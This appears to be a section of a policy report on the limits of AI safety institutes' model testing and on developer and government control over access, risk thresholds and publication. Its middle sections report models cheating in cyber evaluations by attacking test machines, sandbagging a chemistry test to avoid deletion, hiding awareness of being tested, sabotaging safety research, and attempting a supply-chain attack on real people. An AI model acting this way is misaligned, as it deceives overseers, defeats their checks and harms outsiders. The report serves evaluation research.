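The best American example of testing with users comes from another part of NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory. The organisers of ARIA, the programme with the television chatbot, ran fixed prompts and red teaming, and also asked ordinary users to find out about a series without spoilers, plan a meal to suit their diet or plan a trip. The users then filled in a questionnaire about whether the answers were accurate, whether they trusted the application, and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

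The pilot report from NIST (2025) covers 508 annotated conversations and gives example scores for three applications. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. Each application had a different task, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
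| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television chatbot scored nearly twice as high with ordinary users as with fixed prompts, while the meal planner scored less than half as high. If the tests with users are the better guide, a government that ran only the fixed prompts would have underestimated the risk from the chatbot and overestimated the risk from the meal planner.

The numbers are too small to prove that in general. The fixed test of the television chatbot had three questions, all about *Friends*, and the meal planner's had eight. One of the eight asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Other questions might have produced very different scores. The users were also volunteers with an assigned task, so even the "field testing" took place under controlled conditions.

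ARIA has continued, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual that others can use to plan evaluations of this kind. The programme shows that an American government body was able to test applications with users, though the safety institute did not run the tests.

### Other countries made other choices

Britain, America and Japan shaped their institutes at about the same time, and Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that safety evaluations were "at the center" of all three. They trace this approach to Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit. They say it appeals because a test can lead to an action agreed in advance, and because its results give governments a common language for cooperation. The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

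Even so, the institutes differed in how much testing they did themselves. Japan's institute leaves research to its partners and decided to examine evaluation methods, conduct surveys and create standards. The EU AI Office is a regulator, and evaluation is one part of its work. France put more weight on innovation, though the body it set up was called the AI Evaluation Center. Canada had planned an institute much like the British one but had published almost nothing about its work by August 2024. India did not yet have an institute, and the debate there centred on health, education and agriculture.

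Singapore went furthest towards testing products. It made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its safety institute. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that had already deployed AI applications with specialist testing firms. The testers start with a particular use, such as answering customers' questions, and consider what could go wrong there, whereas an institute that starts with a model has to guess how it will be used.

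Araujo and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and listed evaluations among the institutes' activities in six of them. For Singapore, they listed only "research". Nearly all the institutes therefore did some testing, but they did not have to make it the centre of their work.

The critique's first premise is right about the American institute throughout its existence, and about AISI in 2024 and 2026. In 2025 AISI's published work was much more mixed, though most of it still concerned models. The premise fits Japan's institute only in that its subject was evaluation, since it left most of the research to others. The premise fits Singapore's institute least well.

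## What a model test can show about safety in use

The British and American institutes mostly test models, so the value of their work depends on how much people can learn from a model test about the products they use. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives three reasons why a good result is not enough to show that a product is safe: developers can game tests, the version tested may differ from the version sold, and safety depends on who uses a system and where. The British institute, AISI, accepts much of this. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, calls an evaluation a "snapshot" and the science "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. The dispute is therefore about how useful a test is when it cannot certify safety, which depends on the risk being tested.

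### Gaming and contamination

A developer can game a test by training a model on its questions. Developers can also do this by accident, because the internet text that models learn from includes published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. Developers can also skip tests on which their model would do badly.

Both problems mainly affect developers' own reports. AISI chooses its own tests and wants guarantees that developers will not log its questions. According to All Tech Is Human, it also keeps some of its methods confidential. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests confidential test sets too, but warns that governments would need enough in-house expertise to write them.

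A model that has memorised the answers looks safer than it is on a test of bias, but more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as a virology exam. A developer gains little from the second error. A dangerous model is more likely to be judged safe when its score on a test of dangerous knowledge is too low.

AI agents now game tests without help from their developers. In AISI's cyber evaluations, a model has to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems,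 which set off a security alert.

Successful cheating would make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to rule this out, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected their published results. But this takes time, which testers often lack just before a release. Asking the models about their own cheating does not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

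### Models that recognise a test

A score can be too low because the model has noticed it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead evaluators. On a capability test, a model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. On a propensity test, it may behave better than it would in real use.

In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note. According to the note, models that scored high would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then gave enough wrong ones to fail, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

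Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, but they mention it less often when they do. In AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on these disclosures would therefore have found less test awareness in the newer model, even though it identified tests more often.

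AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

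The 96% figure measures only how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, and a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. A figure from Anthropic is more informative about behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside the model during its behavioural audits for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

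A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victims rely on) against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated.

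Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the defence that it only attacked people it believed to be fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because a safe model and one that is only being careful would both behave well.

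### The version tested and the version sold

The Ada Lovelace Institute worries about a "bait-and-switch", in which a safety institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. Its blog post gives no example of a developer doing this on purpose, but it can happen through ordinary product development if a company updates the model, fine-tunes it for a particular job or connects it to new tools after the test.

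AISI lists several of these changes as reasons to test again. It also lists discoveries by outsiders, such as a new way round a model's safeguards or better software for running it as an agent. A test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody has changed the model.

Tight deadlines can widen the gap between the model that is tested and the one that people use. Developers often finish a model shortly before they release it, so AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the final one. AISI says that how similar a proxy needs to be is still an open scientific question.

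Evaluators also have good reasons to test a version that ordinary customers won't get. AISI asks for a "helpful only" model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for release, and it wants to be able to switch the safeguards off. Otherwise, a refusal could hide a dangerous ability that a determined user would find later.

The July incident came from a test of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards on the company's general-release models, such as Fable 5. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. This result is a warning about what the model might do if safeguards failed, and it does not mean that a fifth of customers' agents will attack strangers.

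The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safeguards, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A buyer would need test results for both the bare model and its safeguards, and would still have to check that the product uses those safeguards.

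### Why a clean result proves little

Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed thought a test can reveal danger but cannot prove its absence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. Evaluators who hold 1,000 test conversations with it have a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and after 10,000 conversations the chance is still 37%. They would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

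A single dangerous answer in testing is enough to show that a model can give one. Test conversations without such an answer lower the estimated risk but can't bring it to zero.

Real tests support weaker conclusions than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of what users will ask, and they seldom are. AISI wrote that its automated tests do not mirror real-world usage, and that its expert red teams usually try each scenario only once. AISI later tested whether models sabotage research, and cautioned that it had covered only a limited number of scenarios.

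### One model in two products

The same invented model also shows why deployment context matters. Two companies each build a product on it, and in both products the model fails once in 10,000 conversations. Product A is very popular, and its human reviewers catch 99% of failures before they reach anyone. Product B is much smaller and has no reviewers.

| Invented figures, per day | Product A | Product B |
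|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures by the model | 100 | 5 |
| Failures that reviewers catch | 99 | 0 |
| Failures that reach a user | 1 | 5 |

A safety institute that tested the model would give both products the same score. But Product B lets through five times as many failures as Product A in a twentieth as many conversations, so its failure rate per conversation is 100 times as high.

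The model's score still matters, because halving its failure rate would halve the harm from both products. But Product B's owner could reduce harm more without changing the model. Reviewers who caught 90% of the product's failures would cut them from five a day to one every two days. The table also counts all failures as equally bad, so a wrong dose of medicine, which might kill someone, counts the same as a wrong film recommendation.

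The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point by comparing AI with drugs and aircraft engines. People who test those products have a fairly good idea of how and where customers will use them, so they can weigh the benefits against the harms. For example, a regulator can reject a cancer drug because it does not work well enough to justify its side effects. A general-purpose model has no single use on which to base that judgement. The comparison slightly overstates how well trials cover a drug's uses, because doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for conditions the trials did not cover, but a drug still has a far narrower range of uses than a language model.

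The example also makes model testing look more informative than it is, because it assumes that the model fails equally often in both products. The setting can change how the model behaves.

### The same models in groups

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from. The researchers tested the finished program on another 100 records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

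Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating just 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost $1,445 per patient on average, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

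In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

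Another task was to build a news recommender that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview lost the least, 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. A safety institute therefore could not have predicted the team's behaviour from a test of the single agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

For the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. A coder assigned one module could do it well and leave the missed patients to somebody else. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager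 write down the safety requirements. Diffusion of responsibility explains the news recommender results less well, and the study covered only Anthropic's models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. It compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%, even though the team's agents could message one another. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents did nothing. In Sonnet 5's teams, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen.

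In another setting, a fully booked clinic, agents had to get urgent patients seen in time and rebook the patients who lost their appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%.

Some of these failures are trivial, such as ignoring one person's request in a group food order. But Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that current models can handle individually, so the shortfall came mainly from how the agents worked together. Simple changes often helped. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when agents had to read their messages before checking out, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

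*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) recommends testing whole populations of agents because each agent's choice of road can be plausible while the combined result is poor.

All three are still controlled experiments of a kind that a safety institute could run. They are evidence against relying on tests of one model at a time, but not against laboratory testing in general.

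### Testing closer to use

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends context-specific evaluation, which means testing a particular product for a particular purpose. It wants AISI to develop such tests with sector regulators. It suggested starting with tools that the British government was piloting, such as AI Red Box, and studying how they affect their users. It also wants the people whom AI systems affect to help design the tests, because existing methods are particularly poor at assessing harm to minority groups.

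AISI has moved some way in this direction. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. The researchers check whether it sabotages safety research and whether it can tell the simulation from real use. In later tests of this kind, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. These tests examine a serious risk in a specific setting, but that setting is an AI developer's own workplace. A hospital or a benefits office would need different tests, probably involving real staff, as NIST's ARIA trials involved ordinary users.

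The main objection to doing much more of this is the time and computing it takes. A single run of Paliskara and colleagues' 74 published scenarios with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Testing all their arrangements one after another takes about 370 hours. There are far more than 74 possible products, and AISI cannot test them all before a model comes out. AISI aimed to finish its lightest automated tests within days, while full red teaming and studies with people could take several weeks. Much of the context-specific work can begin only once somebody has chosen a context, and by then a hospital or its regulator knows more about that context than a safety institute does.

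### Dangers that belong to the model

Defenders of model testing can reasonably reply that a model's abilities matter much more in deliberate attacks, which include some of the gravest risks, than in accidents. An accident depends on the product in which it happens, but a person who wants to break into a bank's computers will look for the product with the weakest safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it with their own tools. In the invented example, Product A's reviewers offer no protection against a criminal who uses Product B.

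For such risks, testing a bare model with its safeguards off is close to the right experiment. A low score is also more informative than it would be for accidents. If skilled evaluators with good tools cannot get a model to find serious software flaws, an ordinary product built on it probably cannot find them either. This inference could be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed or if outsiders later find better ways to use it. AISI admits that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities.

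Testing before release also matters because incident reports and studies of real use can begin only when people already have the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. A test before release is therefore the only early warning outsiders can get from the model itself. It can also lead to repairs, as it did before the release of GPT-5. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes finding weaknesses and helping companies strengthen their safeguards as part of AISI's purpose. The need for this work is growing, since AISI reported that advanced systems match or surpass human experts in more and more fields.

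A test measures a model's ability, not the harm that results from it. A model that explains a laboratory procedure perfectly is less dangerous if the user cannot buy the equipment, and a newly found software flaw matters less if engineers fix it quickly. AISI concedes that factors outside an AI system influence the risk. It tries to map the steps from an ability to a real attack, and says that it cannot turn test results into risk assessments without this work. Someone must also decide which score should trigger action, and who makes that decision is a separate dispute.

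The critique's second premise is therefore true of every risk, but it matters much more for some than for others. It matters most for harms that arise from how people and organisations use AI, such as poor medical triage, overreliance on a chatbot, or a team of agents that nobody checks as a whole. A good score for the bare model is very little evidence that a product will avoid these harms. For propensities such as sabotage, bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognising tests. The premise matters least where the danger is a skill that an attacker could take from one product to another, as with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. A model test cannot prove safety there either, but it can give a warning while there is still time to act.

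## Who controls access, pass marks and publication

A model test gives useful warning only if the testers get the model in time, someone has decided which results are too dangerous, and the results reach people who can act on them. Critics who say developers control the arrangement mean that developers make most of the decisions about access, pass marks and publication. In 2024 the critics had a good case on access and a stronger one on pass marks. By the end of 2026 developers refused access less often but still set the pass marks, and in the United States the White House had taken control of publication.

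### Access before release

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to test an unreleased model. Leading developers promised at the Bletchley summit to let governments do so, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three out of four had not given AISI the access it had asked for.

This episode is evidence that developers control testing, since they were able to put it off and AISI could only keep asking. Defenders of the institutes can also reasonably cite it against the claim that developers benefit from testing, because a company that expects to benefit from a test does not usually delay it.

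Access improved fairly quickly after that. AISI and its American counterpart ran joint tests in late 2024, and AISI tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. At least five large American developers have therefore agreed to let the US government test models before release.

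The terms are more generous to CAISI than critics of the early arrangements might expect. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, joint research, and tests in classified environments. Developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from across government can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

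Forty evaluations is a lot for an office with $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. But NIST did not name the models, so the evaluations could cover 40 models or several versions of ten. NIST also says that the agreements help to drive "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway.

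Developers do not set all the terms. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the government's AI Action Plan. But the commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, which is in tension with Khlaaf's demand for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's duties, including its management of these agreements. The agreements depend on goodwill from both sides, and a future commerce secretary could drop them as easily as a developer could.

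Time is another limit. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework for companies to voluntarily submit their models for government review. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, companies can do so up to 30 days before wider release, whereas an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. Thirty days is plenty for AISI's lightest automated tests but tight for full red teaming and studies with people, especially if the developer is expected to fix problems afterwards. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could also submit its model two days before launch and still comply.

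Voluntary access could influence testers even when no company refuses it. If an institute finds an embarrassing flaw in one model and hopes to test the same company's next model in three months, its staff might describe the flaw a little more gently. There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has done this, but it would be hard to find, because a softened report looks much like a cautious one.

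### How nuclear power got its pass marks

Someone has to decide whether a test result is acceptable, which means setting a risk threshold, the level of risk above which action must be taken. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over setting these thresholds, whereas society as a whole decided them for nuclear power. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute and write mainly about military uses of AI.

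They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts should estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people and how badly. In a democracy, he thought, they should leave it to elected representatives, regulators and the public to decide how much of that risk to accept.

Starr gave a simple example of why measurement cannot settle the second question. One accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause the same number of lost days, but many people would still call the first accident worse, and others could disagree without having miscalculated.

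Once a society has chosen its threshold, engineers can work backwards from it. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate this with Safety Integrity Levels, a formal scale for how reliably a safety system must work when something goes wrong.

| Safety Integrity Level | How often the system may fail when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
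| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the tank will explode unless a valve opens. If the public will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may therefore fail no more than 0.05% of the times it is needed, which is Level 3. An inspector can test the valve against that figure. Without the public's limit, the inspector could still measure how often the valve fails, but could not say whether it was good enough. Khlaaf and Myers West think people who evaluate AI models are in this position.

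Starr also proposed specific figures for nuclear power in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). The upper bound was one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks that people normally accept, and the design target was one per 100 million (10⁻⁸). The wide gap between them left room for errors in the estimates. Khlaaf and Myers West quote both figures in a footnote and repeat an error from Starr's abstract, which does not affect the argument. The abstract equates 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01. For ten million people living near reactors, the upper bound would allow 1,000 deaths a year and the target one death every ten years, or one every year if Starr meant 0.1.

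The history of these numbers is a bigger problem for Khlaaf and Myers West, because technologists from industry tried to shape the thresholds for nuclear power too. When Starr proposed the numbers, he worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes his approach as building heavily on the industry's economic self-interest. A company that would lose an expensive plant in an accident has good reason to prevent one. But Starr also wanted the regulator to require protections that help the public but not the plant, such as remote sites and containment buildings. An industry association and a reactor company, General Atomic, also made proposals.

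The regulator, not the industry experts, chose the numbers. NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* recounts that the regulator sponsored two public workshops in 1981, then collected public comments and held four public meetings in 1982. In 1983 it adopted a different rule from Starr's for a two-year trial. Under this rule, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. This part of the history supports Khlaaf and Myers West well, because industry experts proposed numbers and a public body also listened to other people before deciding.

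The dates give less support to Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Congress's 1954 nuclear law required "adequate protection" without defining it. According to the NRC's history, regulators did not directly address how safe was safe enough, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from the usual type of American reactor. The United States therefore licensed reactors for many years without a numerical threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that agreeing on one can take decades. The lack of agreed thresholds for AI in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, is therefore weak evidence that anybody had taken control of setting them. The more important difference is that nuclear regulators could refuse a licence in the meantime, a power the safety institutes lack.

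The nuclear precedent also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the risk the institutes work on most. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by watching many valves, but nobody can estimate in the same way how often a person will decide to attack a hospital's computers with an AI model. Khlaaf and Myers West ask for numerical thresholds for an AI system that identifies military targets. Their case is stronger there than it would be for misuse, because the system's mistakes can be counted.

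### Who sets the pass marks for AI

In practice, developers set most of the pass marks. Khlaaf and Myers West describe this as a seizure of power, but governments had asked developers to do it. Under the commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies were to "set out thresholds" at which a severe risk would be intolerable.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe the result. They cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of 12 published company policies contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities and nine gave conditions for halting a release. But the companies often rely on their own private tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a line. The lines are also in different places. Anterola and colleagues compared the rules on cyber-attacks at three companies:

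- OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
- Google DeepMind has one level, which depends on whether the model would help attackers enough to cause severe additional harm.
- Anthropic has none. An earlier version of its policy postponed the decision, and the version of February 2026 dropped the category.

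In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Both models sometimes completed the attack, though Mythos Preview did so more often. Yet only GPT-5.5 triggered a cyber threshold in its developer's rules, because Anthropic's rules had no such threshold.

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public, as Gizmodo notes, and gave it to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for security flaws. This was a stronger precaution than many written policies would have demanded, but Anthropic could have chosen otherwise without breaking its own rules. AISI had measured the same ability in both models and had no pass mark of its own to apply to either.

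Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, based on the harm a model is expected to add. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and by the damage from each success. They calculate this with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the yearly damage is $50 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the damage rises to $150 million, so the model adds $100 million.

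Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If giving access only to vetted customers cuts the added damage to a tenth, the model adds $10 million in damage. A threshold of $50 million would therefore stop the public release but allow the restricted one. A threshold based only on ability gives the same result for both releases, because the model's hacking ability doesn't depend on who uses it.

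The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues call their own values for cyber-attacks illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to justify any number. As a baseline, they use a recent estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A determined company could find plenty to dispute in a threshold based on such figures, but it would have to argue in public, with assumptions that others could check.

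Legislators in California and New York have made a start by requiring developers to reduce "catastrophic" risks, which their laws define as contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe an event must be, but not how likely it must be before a developer has to act. Starr wanted the public to decide that likelihood.

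Competition makes the gap more serious. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a weak threshold, its rivals come under pressure to match it. The developers partly agree. Anthropic calls safety a "collective action problem", and Google DeepMind accepts that its own framework protects society only if other developers offer similar protection. On pass marks, the critics' claim about control is mostly right, and would be even if every developer chose its thresholds in good faith.

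### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump's executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. They were worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep evaluating models internally.

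The order set up a separate, classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says three agencies share responsibility for it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff under Trump. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

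Ted Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican Party, objected to the halt and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe models. Both CAISI evaluations he cites are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

This was typical of CAISI, which under that name had published evaluations only of Chinese models. American developers who wanted to silence CAISI would have been unlikely to start with reports on the faults of their Chinese competitors. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before the halt.

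The same record supports a different complaint, that well before June 2026 an American hospital choosing between American models could learn very little from its own government's tests of them. Publishing so little suits developers. They may have made it a condition of early access, or officials may have wanted it for security reasons. The published descriptions of the agreements do not settle which.

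By November the body, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the findings could now be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others hoped that the connection would bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Later that month it published a draft guide to uplift studies, which covers how to test models rather than which models did badly.

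### What AISI has been able to publish

The British institute kept publishing, including unflattering reports on models that cheat, safeguards that can be broken and the Mythos 5 incident. Defenders can fairly argue that a body controlled by developers would not have published all of them.

AISI's findings on safeguards and cheating are better evidence of its independence than its findings on capabilities. When AISI reports that a model can carry out a long and difficult cyber-attack, customers and investors also learn that the model is extremely capable, so the developer may not mind. The developer gets no similar benefit from a report that its safeguards fail after a few hours.

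AISI has not devoted a post to GPT-5, despite the vulnerabilities it found in the model. It may have a good reason, since publishing them could help people get assistance with biological weapons. But readers cannot tell whether AISI withheld a result for safety or at a developer's request. AISI could publish a short notice saying that a test had taken place and why it was withholding the details, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

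### A review framework that only some companies saw

Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to complete the framework for voluntary reviews. They finished on time, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and arranged to brief invited companies. They did not publish the framework.

Even the biggest developers seem to have had little say over the final text. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Still, these companies were better placed than most. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreements with CAISI for that kind of testing.

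Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry within the industry that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. A start-up preparing to release its first advanced model, for example, would not know which tests the government would run, who would see the model, or what would happen if the results were bad. Google could ask an official these questions at the briefing. The start-up could skip the voluntary review, but it would then have nothing to show a customer who had come to expect one. The secrecy could therefore give large developers an advantage over small ones, even if no large developer had asked for it.

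Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Critics of the safety institutes usually complain instead that voluntary testing demands too little. Neither side can know who is right without reading the framework.

The White House's framework for testing AI models was still hidden from the public on 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government responded with 132 pages of records. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus obtained the records from the group and described the disclosure as "very partly" a revelation in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been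 partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the group.

In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West had warned about the combination of corporate secrecy, which hides how a company builds its models, and military classification, which hides how the armed forces use them. The framework extended a similar combination to models the general public uses.

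### Control by developers and control by the White House

The secrecy of 2026 is poor evidence that developers control the institutes, because the government imposed it and had security reasons for doing so. Some of those reasons are good, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for doing it again. Security is a much weaker reason to hide the procedures of a review, such as how long it lasts and how a company can dispute the outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held public workshops to discuss how many deaths would be acceptable, even during the Cold War.

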